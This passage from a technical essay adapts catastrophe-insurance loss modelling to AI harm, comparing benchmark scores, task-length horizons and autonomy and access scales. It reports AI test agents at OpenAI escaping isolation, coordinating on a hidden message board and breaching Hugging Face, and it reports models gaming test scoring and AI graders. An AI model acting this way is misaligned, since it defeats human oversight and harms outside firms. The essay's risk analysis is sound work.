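The equivalent for AI would be a record of attempted attacks on firms, including the failed ones, with the strength of each. Capability scores can't replace this record because they don't determine how often attacks are attempted. The record would need frequent updating as attackers' habits change.

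Khosravikia and Clayton list two further criteria. Practicality is the slope $b$. If it is near zero, the measure can't separate strong events from weak ones. Proficiency is $\beta/b$, the scatter divided by the slope. They object that the slope depends on the range of values a measure takes, so comparing slopes can mislead when the candidates have very different scales. They replace $b$ with the share of the observed range of $\ln D$ that the fitted line covers. The same caution applies to AI measures, since one candidate may run from 0 to 100% and another from seconds to days.

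### What the tests would mean for AI harm

The obvious choice for $D$ is the money lost, but many attempts cause no loss, and zero has no logarithm. Engineers meet a similar difficulty at the other end of the scale, because a collapsed building has no meaningful drift. GEM's *Efficiency*, a documentation page for OpenQuake's modelling toolkit, counts only the records under which the building stays up. A modeller of AI harm could split the problem in two, with the regression above for attempts that cost something and a logistic regression for whether an attempt succeeds:

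$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + b \ln IM$$

where $p$ is the probability of success. This version has no $\beta$, but relative sufficiency still works. Suppose one measure puts the chance of success at 50% and another at 80%. If the attempt succeeds, the second measure gains $\log_2(0.8/0.5)$ = 0.68 bits, and if it fails it loses 1.32 bits. If 80% of such attempts do succeed, it gains 0.28 bits on average.

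Magnitude and distance have no direct counterparts, so the modeller has to choose the facts that should add nothing once the intensity is known. At least five deserve a test:

| Fact | Why it might still matter at the same measured intensity |
|---|---|
| Model family | Two models with equal scores may differ in skills that the test leaves out, or in what they refuse to do |
| Release date | Defenders learn and repair, so the same attempt may achieve less a year later |
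| Software around the model | Tools, memory and automatic retries can get more out of the same model than the test set-up did |
| Attacker's skill | An expert can correct the model's mistakes, and a novice may not notice them |
| Victim's sector | An hour without computers may cost a hospital more than a wholesaler |

The victim's sector is a fact about the target, like a building's construction type, so it needs different treatment. Once the modeller has picked the curve for that kind of firm, the sector should add no further information. The comparison can also cover a whole portfolio, as *Selection of optimal intensity measures in probabilistic seismic demand models* does for highway bridges.

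### An efficient score that gives the wrong loss

In an invented example, eight attackers target similar firms, each using an AI model with a known benchmark score. Two attackers also run the model inside agent software, which lets it use tools and retry failed steps. The fitted curve for damage, in thousands of dollars, is $D = 12.7 \times \text{score}^{0.99}$.

| Score | Agent software | Loss ($ thousand) | Fitted median ($ thousand) | Error $\varepsilon$ |
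|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 90 | 123 | −0.31 |
| 10 | no | 110 | 123 | −0.11 |
| 20 | no | 210 | 244 | −0.15 |
| 20 | yes | 460 | 244 | +0.63 |
| 40 | no | 380 | 485 | −0.24 |
| 40 | yes | 850 | 485 | +0.56 |
| 80 | no | 740 | 961 | −0.26 |
| 80 | no | 860 | 961 | −0.11 |

The score is efficient, because it cuts the standard deviation of the log losses from 0.90 to a $\beta$ of 0.41 and accounts for 83% of their variance. But it is not sufficient, because the errors average +0.60 for the attacks with agent software and −0.20 for the others. The difference of 0.80 has a p-value below 0.001 and means that agent software multiplies the loss by about 2.2 at any given score.

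Suppose that a year later every attacker uses agent software. For a score of 40, the curve still gives a median loss of 485,000 dollars, but losses now centre on about 880,000, so the estimate is 45% too low. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. With 800 attacks in the original proportions, the standard error would fall from 0.14 to 0.014, but the curve would stay where it is. Recording the software as a second variable would remove the bias in this example.

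The modeller found the problem only because the losses followed the score closely. If other causes had scattered the losses with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group, the same difference between two attacks and six would have had a p-value of about 0.27, and the score would have passed the sufficiency test. A noisy measure can look sufficient because the noise hides the effects of other variables, so a pass from a small set of incidents is weak evidence of sufficiency.

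If none of the eight attackers had used agent software, the data would have contained no trend, however many attacks there were. Release date always has this problem, because the modeller fits the curve to released models and applies it to unreleased ones.

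## Capability scores and task length as measures of intensity

Wind models use gust speeds from weather stations. For AI harm, the closest available equivalents are test results, which developers and outside testers publish for many new models. A test result is more like an earthquake's magnitude than the shaking at a site. Records of the attempts that reach firms would be closer to the shaking, but modellers have few of them. Modellers can judge each candidate measure by asking whether repeated measurements agree, whether the scale still has room for higher values, whether anyone can forecast its future values, whether it relates to harm, and whether it would pass the sufficiency test for facts such as model family and release date.

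### Tests of hacking skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score many AI systems. Murray and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, set three conditions for using one as a risk indicator, a measurable quantity on which a risk estimate depends. The best models must still score well below the maximum. Researchers must accept the benchmark as meaningful, which the team judges by citations and by its place on influential leaderboards. The tasks must also match the steps of the attack in question, which experts in the field check independently. The team adds three constraints to keep the estimation simple. It excludes benchmarks that use another AI system as the grader, because changing the grader would invalidate old results. It prefers a few realistic tasks to many multiple-choice questions. It also requires tasks that can be ranked by difficulty, so that solving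 a hard task implies solving the easier ones.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these criteria to 24 cyber benchmarks and bases its estimates on two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. It measures a puzzle's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programs that pay people for reporting them, and the model has to detect, exploit or patch each one. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025 and Claude 4.5 about 60% later that year. The best BountyBench score in the study is 12.5%, or five tasks out of 40.

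These scores are out of date as of December 2026. Cybench scores tripled during 2025, and the UK government's testers have since found near-perfect results on the longest tasks in their own similar suite, so Cybench scores are probably at or near their maximum. BountyBench scores had more room to rise, but the 2025 results do not indicate how much room remains.

Repeatability is better because the tasks and scoring stay fixed, but 40 tasks give only a coarse measurement. If the 40 are a sample of all the puzzles Cybench might have contained, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so models that score 55% and 65% could easily be equally good.

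SaferAI's criteria also conflict with each other. A test needs harder and more open-ended tasks to stay unsaturated, but a fixed scoring rule handles such tasks badly. An AI grader would avoid this problem, but the model being tested may tailor its answers to the grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late November 2026, as very good at going after whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

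The criteria don't include forecastability or sufficiency, and the two benchmarks would probably fail on sufficiency. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark covers social engineering (manipulating people), and that they extrapolate from hacking scores instead. The Arup fraud depended on a convincing video call, so two models with the same Cybench score could differ greatly in how much they would have helped the fraudsters.

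### One index built from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids dependence on any one test. It treats each score as the result of a contest between a model and a benchmark:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ succeeds on benchmark } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-d_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $d_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch estimates all three sets of numbers together, so it can compare models that took different tests. When a benchmark saturates, Epoch can add a harder one and the scale continues upwards, which is the index's main advantage over Cybench. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 167, according to Epoch's page on the newer model.

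The index has also been fairly easy to forecast. Epoch estimates that it has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported a less reassuring result in November. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the company's own benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7 left out newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly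 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The index relates only loosely to harm, because it averages over skills that have little to do with attacking a firm. Its recent acceleration may also be uneven across skills. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models against them. Breaking into a system also has a clear outcome, but deceiving a finance employee is harder to train for in this way. A ten-point rise in the index may therefore mean a large gain for intruders and a smaller one for fraudsters.

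Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another but doesn't establish by how much. This does little harm to a damage curve within the range of the data, because the shape of the fitted curve can adjust for the uneven steps. It matters when modellers extend the curve beyond the data, as they nearly always do with AI.

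Suppose three successive models have index scores of 130, 140 and 150, can finish tasks of 1, 2 and 4 hours, and are used in attacks that cause average losses of $1 million, $2 million and $4 million. The next model scores 160 and finishes 8-hour tasks. A modeller who treats loss as proportional to task length predicts an average loss of $8 million, while one who fits a straight line to the index predicts $5.3 million. Three data points give little reason to prefer either prediction.

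### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon has units that anyone can understand. Its testers give an AI system over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record whether it succeeds. They also pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and note how long each one takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, a logistic curve that predicts success from the human time:

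$$P(\text{success} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{k}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $H$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The formula resembles a fragility curve, with the AI system in place of the building, task length as the load, failure as the damage, and $H$ as the median $\theta$. Task length is measured in human time, and the system usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a horizon of 10 hours doesn't mean that it works alone for 10 hours.

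The latest results are from 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

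The previous suite had the same weakness. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, so the uncertainty ranges were wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. It also records that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12 when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

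Cheating caused a larger disagreement a month later. METR checks for runs in which a system exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. Its estimate of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those runs. Counting them as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, equivalent to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. If losses rose in proportion to the horizon, estimates of losses would also vary 24-fold for the same model and the same set of runs.

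How to count cheating also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants software written gets nothing from a system that games the test, but for an insurer, a system that looks for unauthorised ways round an obstacle may be more dangerous than its score without cheating suggests.

Forecasts of the time horizon have predicted its direction well but its pace poorly. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the early 2026 figures, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

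The horizon relates more naturally to harm than the index does. Suppose that breaking into a firm would take a human expert 40 hours, and that $k$ = 1. A system with a 10-hour horizon would succeed 20% of the time, one with a 40-hour horizon 50% of the time, and one with an 80-hour horizon 67% of the time. METR's human testers come to each task with little background knowledge, which makes them more like an intruder in an unfamiliar network than the firm's own staff.

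The calculation works only if real attacks resemble the test tasks, and evidence from ordinary work suggests a large gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a 50% horizon of around three hours rather than a week. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 to 41 times the real-work figures at Google and OpenAI.

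A constant ratio between test and real-world results would not be a problem, because the modeller would fit the curve to real losses and the constant $a$ would absorb the ratio. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that also holds for attacks, a curve fitted to one year's data will overstate losses in the next. But OpenAI's staff may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

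### The British cyber version

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, makes a similar measurement for hacking alone. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. Experts' actual times are available for over a third of the tasks, and AISI estimates the rest. A model's published horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time using at most 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

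AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over one year, the first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth and the second 5.9-fold. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Leaving out any single earlier model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the instability comes from the new models.

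Both models also completed the longest tasks in AISI's set. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five, then the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. If the six are a random sample of long tasks, a perfect result is compatible with a success rate as low as about 61% on such tasks, since a model with that rate would complete all six about 5% of the time ($0.61^6$). It is also compatible with success on every task several times as long. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate the horizon.

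The token limit keeps scores within the range the scale can measure, but it preserves the comparison between models only if it reduces their measured capability in the same proportion. AISI reports that newer models gain disproportionately from a larger token budget, so the limit narrows the measured gap between new and old models. An attacker who can pay for more tokens doesn't face the limit.

AISI's suite comes closest to measuring intrusion skill, but its tasks are undefended. AISI cautions that the results don't show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems. Its larger simulated network attacks also omit active defenders.

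### A wind gauge that stops at 45

In the example of storms hitting a thousand firms, the wind scale would saturate if every gauge stopped at 45 m/s. Storms with 45 m/s and 60 m/s gusts would then have the same reading, although the weaker storm destroys 15% of the value it reaches and the stronger 41%. The weaker storm reaches an average of 10 firms a year and the stronger 1.6, so a modeller who fitted a damage curve to claims would find an average damage ratio of about 19% at a reading of 45 m/s.

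The model gets the average annual loss from the two storms right, at 21.6 million dollars, because its overestimate for one cancels its underestimate for the other. But it estimates the loss from the worst storm at about 1.5 billion dollars, when the true loss is 3.28 billion. An insurer relying on the model would therefore set a sound basic price but hold far too little capital.

Now suppose that 60 m/s storms become ten times as frequent. The true average annual loss from the two storms rises to about 81 million dollars, but the gauges still read 45 m/s, the curve still gives 19%, and the estimated loss is 48 million. A modeller whose AI benchmark has saturated has the same problem. Each new generation of models adds events at the top score, and losses at that score rise with no change in the score to explain them. Among those events, release date would predict losses better than the score,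 so a measure that passed the sufficiency test before it saturated would start to fail it.

Extending a benchmark to longer tasks takes time and money. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, raising the benchmark's ceiling from 16 to 32 hours would keep it useful for less than four more months.

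### Half the time or four times in five

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success and takes both from the same fitted curve. In the formula above, the 80% horizon is $H \times 4^{-1/k}$. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if $k$ = 1 and 37.5 minutes if $k$ = 0.5. A model with a 50% horizon of 6 hours and $k$ = 1 has an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, so it ranks behind the 10-hour model with $k$ = 0.5 at 50% success but ahead of it at 80%. The choice of success level can therefore change which system a modeller treats as more dangerous.

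METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

For criminals who can easily try again, the 50% level is probably the better guide, and even that may be too strict, because retries raise the chance of success. They raise it less than they would if attempts were independent. METR found that, on tasks near its horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed third has an even chance, three tries raise overall success from 50% to 62.5%, compared with 87.5% for independent attempts, and no number of tries raises it past 67%. But an attacker who is free to choose victims can move on from the firms where the system always fails.

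Neither level is much help to a firm that lets its own agent work unattended, because the firm cares about the failures. At an 80% success rate, one task in five goes wrong, but the horizon is the same whether the agent stops and asks for help or deletes the customer database. An intensity measure for this kind of event has to include what the agent did when it failed.

### The best model, or the best one an attacker can get

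Published horizons mostly cover public models, but AI companies have stronger ones internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is hard to see from public releases alone but clear once internal models are included. These internal models matter for criminal attacks only if someone steals them or the company releases them. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around a commercial model's safeguards or by modifying a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. This cautious assumption may overstate what an ordinary criminal uses.

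Suppose that criminals are eight months behind the frontier and that horizons double every four months. Their horizon is then a quarter of the frontier value. A curve fitted to frontier scores would still give the right losses as long as the gap stayed at eight months. If a developer released a strong model that anyone could download and the gap fell to four months, the criminals' horizon would double while the frontier score stayed the same. A modeller who wants to predict losses from crime should therefore record the score of the best model that criminals can obtain, and track the gap separately.

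For accidents, the relevant score is instead that of the model involved. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under test at OpenAI, so scores for public models would have been the wrong input for that event. A mid-sized firm whose own agent misbehaves may be running a model that is a generation old.

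## Combining capability, autonomy and affordances

A capability score describes a model, but the harm the model can do to a firm also depends on how often a person checks its actions and on its affordances, which are the tools, permissions, network access and resources it has. Earthquake engineers faced a similar problem when a single number described the shaking at a building too crudely. Some of them turned to vector-valued intensity measures, which use two or more numbers together.

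### Peaks and valleys in the shaking

The usual single number is the oscillator measure, which engineers call spectral acceleration. Baker and Cornell (2005), in *A vector-valued ground motion intensity measure consisting of spectral acceleration and epsilon*, added a second number, epsilon. For an earthquake of known magnitude and distance, a prediction equation gives the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the logarithm of spectral acceleration $S_a$. Epsilon is the number of standard deviations by which the recorded value differs from that mean:

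$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln S_a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If the median is 0.46 g (g is the acceleration of gravity) and $\sigma$ is 0.6, a record of 1.13 g has an epsilon of 1.5.

A record with a high epsilon usually has a peak at the building's period, meaning that the shaking is unusually strong there and closer to average at other periods. The building responds to those other periods too, because it vibrates in several ways at once and because damage softens it and lengthens its natural period. Engineers normally scale their records to the same spectral acceleration before running them through a computer model of the building. Scaling doesn't change epsilon, but it leaves a record with a peak weaker at the other periods than a record with a valley, so the record with a peak does less damage.

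Baker and Cornell ran 40 records through a model of a seven-storey concrete building. At the same spectral acceleration, records with an epsilon of 0 typically caused about 34% more drift than records with an epsilon of 1.5. A difference of half a unit of magnitude changed the drift by about 16%. The statistical evidence at any one level of shaking was modest, with a median p-value of 0.05 for drift and 0.14 for collapse. The effect on drift had the same sign at all 13 levels they tabulated, but they used the same 40 records each time, so this is weaker support than 13 independent results would be.

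Leaving out epsilon biases the results because the shaking that destroys buildings is unusual. At a hypothetical site where a single fault produces only magnitude 6.5 earthquakes 8 kilometres away, with median shaking of 0.46 g, all shaking above 0.46 g has a positive epsilon. But records chosen without regard to epsilon have an average epsilon of about zero, and scaling them up to extreme levels makes them too harsh at the other periods. Including epsilon cut the estimated yearly rate of collapse by 43% for the seven-storey building, and by at least 40% for 14 of the 16 structures that Baker and Cornell tested.

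### From a curve to a surface

The loss calculation changes in two places. The hazard module must supply a joint rate, which is the yearly rate of each level of spectral acceleration times the probability of each epsilon at that level. The damage curve becomes a surface that gives the probability of collapse, or the distribution of drift, for each pair of spectral acceleration and epsilon. Baker and Cornell estimate this surface one level of shaking at a time, with a logistic curve for collapse and a straight line for the logarithm of drift. They recommend leaving epsilon out of the collapse estimate at any level where two or fewer records cause collapse, because a single record could determine the slope.

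With capability $c$, autonomy $a$ and affordances $f$ in place of the two earthquake variables, the average annual loss at firm $k$ is

$$E_k \sum_{c,a,f} \lambda_k(c)\,P(a \mid c)\,P(f \mid c,a)\,D(c,a,f)$$

where $E_k$ is the value exposed, $\lambda_k(c)$ is the yearly rate of incidents at firm $k$ that involve a model of capability $c$, and $D$ is the expected damage ratio for that combination. The two probabilities describe how people deploy models of that capability.

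Suppose an incident with a certain model costs $2,000 if the firm keeps its agent on an isolated computer and $200,000 if the agent can reach the firm's network. If half of the agents have network access, the average loss is $101,000. If 90% have access a year later, the average is $180,200. A curve based on capability alone would still give $101,000. With a surface, the modeller changes only $P(f \mid c,a)$, which here is the share of agents with network access.

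Standard hazard software already calculates the corresponding probabilities for epsilon, which is one reason Baker and Cornell preferred epsilon to measuring the shaking at a second period directly. A modeller of AI harm would have to survey firms to learn which permissions they give to which models, and repeat the survey as habits change.

### A scale for each variable

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries to AI systems. Assessors consider a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances, and the parts of society it could harm. They then judge the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, with each likelihood band covering a factor of ten.

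The framework rates capabilities and specialist knowledge on scales from 1 to 9. On the scale for how well a system models the world, a level 3 system can simulate the direct consequences of its own outputs, and a level 6 system can model other intelligent agents. Level 8 extends to "alternate planes of existence", which nobody could test. The levels are meant to help assessors form a judgement, but a damage surface needs something testers can measure, such as the time horizon, despite its faults.

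Wisakanto and colleagues classify autonomy as a capability, which makes sense for a developer asking what a system can do unaided. A damage model needs a measure of how far the user actually lets the system act unaided. Chin places autonomy on a spectrum between humans and AI but doesn't define any levels on it. One way to measure autonomy is to count the actions a system can take before a person reviews them.

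Wisakanto and colleagues list six headings for affordances: system cybersecurity, release process, tool accessibility, access control, speed and scale, and resource access. The framework gives examples of the harm that affordances could lead to at six levels of severity, rather than a progression like the one for capabilities. Using those examples as a scale would mean inferring intensity from damage, as the Mercalli scale does. The lowest severity level starts at 10 million dollars, which is the total exposure of one of the thousand mid-sized firms.

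The scales below are one possible set for a damage surface. The boundaries are illustrative.

| Level | Capability: task length at 50% success | Autonomy: actions before a person reviews them | Affordances: most powerful access granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 15 minutes | None, because the system only gives advice | Text only |
| 2 | 15 minutes to 2 hours | 1 | An isolated computer |
| 3 | 2 to 16 hours | 2 to 20 | Reading the internet or company files |
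| 4 | 16 to 128 hours | 21 to 500 | Sending messages and changing records |
| 5 | Over 128 hours | More than 500, or no review | Payments or administrator rights |

Capability and autonomy have units, so a modeller can move the boundaries between levels or drop the levels altogether. Affordances are a list of permissions with no natural order. For example, an agent that can pay invoices but can't read any files isn't clearly more dangerous than one that can alter every customer record.

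The affordance scale also overlaps with exposure, so it should record only the kind of access. Two firms that let their agents make payments are both at level 5, even if one account holds $100,000 and the other $5 million. The account balances belong in the exposure module.

### Unequal models, equal losses

A weak model with the right permission can do as much harm as a strong model without that permission. The invented figures below show the expected loss per incident for a firm with 10 million dollars exposed. They assume that the firm's own agent causes the damage and that its autonomy stays the same.

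| Access granted | 1-hour model | 8-hour model | 64-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated computer | $10 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Firm's network | $10,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Payments, up to a limit | $50,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The 64-hour model on an isolated computer and the 8-hour model with payment rights both cost the firm $100,000. With payment rights, even a weak model can pay a fake invoice, but the payment limit reduces the losses from a strong one. An isolated agent does harm only if it escapes, so the first row multiplies the loss in the second row by an assumed chance of escape of 0.1%, 1% and 10% for the three models.

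Moving from the 1-hour to the 64-hour model multiplies the loss by 10,000 on an isolated computer, by 100 on the network and by 8 with payment rights. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to look for interactions between pairs of features. In their example with three features, advanced reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged system access could together enable sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would.

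### What OpenAI's agents could reach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how far agents' actual access can differ from what their developer intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking hacking tests under weaker safeguards than those on the company's public products. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access, although they could install software through an internal service. That intended access is roughly level 2 on the affordance scale.

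The agents found flaws in that service and used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that users had exposed publicly, and got into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of servers, gained administrator-level control in places and obtained a limited amount of private data. By then they had level 5 access.

METR (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through the unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking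 incident* (2026).

The best evidence for treating affordances as a separate variable is how the agents' budgets and contact with each other affected what they did. Greenblatt describes an agent that passed its work to another with the same task but a larger budget, and the second agent then directed much of the group's research into cheating the test. OpenAI writes that pooling work across separate runs gave the agents abilities well beyond those of any one of them. Testing a single agent on an ordinary budget would have given the same score whether or not the agents could pool their work. But the second agent in Greenblatt's example also built on the first one's work, so the example doesn't show how much the extra budget contributed.

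However, capability and affordances were not independent, because the agents gained most of their access through their own skill. OpenAI rebuilt the internal service after an outage in early July, which wiped the message board. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access. The joint rate can account for this because $P(f \mid c,a)$ lets access depend on capability.

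The modeller still has to decide which access to record. Administrator control of Hugging Face's servers was partly a result of the attack, so a measure that included it would include some of the damage it was supposed to predict. The access that OpenAI granted is a better choice because the modeller can know it before anything goes wrong. The chance of escape is then a separate quantity that rises with capability, as in the first row of the invented table. To estimate it, the modeller would also need to know how many comparable runs stayed inside their limits.

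The calculation must also account for the number of agents. The breach was a single event, so the 700 agents can't be counted as 700 events. Wisakanto and colleagues' heading of speed and scale would cover the number of agents, while Chin treats single-agent versus multi-agent risk as a separate dimension.

As for autonomy, the oversight agents actually receive can differ from what was intended, just as the access they obtain can differ from what they were granted. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet use in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant it was.

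The three variables might fail a sufficiency test, because none of them measures how a model behaves when it gets stuck. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. A model with the same capability, autonomy and access might have done no harm if it had stopped and reported failure. Greenblatt attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of it to an internal model that the investigators called highly persistent. This doesn't establish that persistence made the difference, since the split also depends on how many agents ran on each model.

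OpenAI's planned response would change several variables at once. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists network protections, access protections and confined execution, which limit affordances, as well as closer monitoring and changes to training. If breaches become rarer, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

### Filling 125 cells

Three variables with five levels each make $5^3 = 125$ combinations. If losses within a combination scatter with a $\beta$ of 0.8, the modeller needs 64 incidents per combination to get a standard error of 0.1, or 8,000 in total. Accepting a standard error of 0.4, a factor of about 1.5 either way, reduces this to four incidents per combination, or 500 in total. Even 500 would be enough only if they were spread evenly, but real incidents would cluster in the few combinations that people use most.

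Wisakanto and colleagues avoid working through every combination. In their bottleneck analysis, they raise one feature to its highest plausible level, keep the others fixed, and look for points where new kinds of harm become possible. On the 125-cell surface, varying one variable at a time from a baseline covers 13 cells, and varying up to two covers 61. In the other 64 cells, all three variables differ from the baseline. For interactions among three or more features, they rely on a catalogue of known and imagined threats. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it doesn't provide a damage ratio for each cell.

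A single weighted score needs the least data. The modeller weights the three variables, adds them up and fits one curve to the total, which takes about four numbers. However, the score can't represent interactions. In the invented table, the 64-hour model on an isolated computer and the 8-hour model with payment rights cause the same loss, so payment rights must add as much to the score as an eightfold increase in task length. The 8-hour model on an isolated computer and the 1-hour model with payment rights must then also have the same predicted loss, but their losses in the table are $2,000 and $50,000. Changing the shape of the curve can't fix this, because both cases have the same score.

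Engineers have tried a similar shortcut, averaging the spectral acceleration over a range of periods. This worked well for the seven-storey hotel in Jalayer and colleagues' study, but Baker and Cornell warn that it makes the measure less efficient for a building that responds mainly at one period.

A conditional model keeps the variables separate and uses a formula to link the cells. A regression on the logarithm of the loss has eight coefficients if it includes an intercept and terms for each variable, each pair and all three together. It can represent the interactions in the invented table, but it assumes that they follow a simple pattern. On logarithmic scales, a straight line through the losses for the isolated computer gives about $13, $1,260 and $126,000, which is fairly close to the true values. But for a 512-hour model, the same line predicts a loss of $12.6 million, which is more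 than the firm's total exposure. A conditional model also produces estimates for cells with no incidents, without indicating that they are extrapolations.

The modeller could instead fit a separate curve for each affordance class, as wind modellers do for brick offices and wooden houses. Each curve can then have its own shape, so the modeller doesn't have to rank permissions. But each curve uses only the incidents in its own class. If 200 incidents are split evenly among five classes, each curve is fitted to 40, and the standard errors of its parameters are about 2.2 times as large as they would be with all 200. These curves also leave out autonomy, and splitting each class by autonomy's five levels would require 25 curves.

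Separate curves also depend on assigning each agent to the right class. If the modeller classifies agents by the access they were granted, the curve for isolated agents includes the chance of escape at the time of the incidents. That chance may rise as models improve, in which case the curve would understate losses.

When there are few incidents, combining these methods seems most defensible. A model with three broad classes of granted access, each with a two-parameter curve, and a two-parameter estimate of how the chance of escape rises with capability needs only eight parameters. Autonomy could enter as a single multiplier until there are enough data to test whether its effect differs between classes. Baker and Cornell made a similar compromise because there were too few recorded earthquakes to match magnitude, distance and epsilon all at once. They suggested matching distance less strictly,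 since it had shown no significant effect on the building's response. A modeller of AI harm could choose what to drop in the same way, but only after collecting incidents for which all three variables are known.

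## How cyber catastrophe models decide which firms are hit and how badly

Cyber insurers cover losses from attacks on computer systems and from failures of those systems. They have also seen few very large events and have no equivalent of wind speed, so their catastrophe models start from the technology that firms share. Laux and colleagues describe a cyber event as having four components: a threat actor, the actor's methods, a single point of failure and the impacts. InsuranceNewsNet's *CyberCube Updates Portfolio Manager to Reflect Evolving Cyber Trends*, which covers CyberCube's 2022 model, describes an event's footprint as the set of companies it affects.

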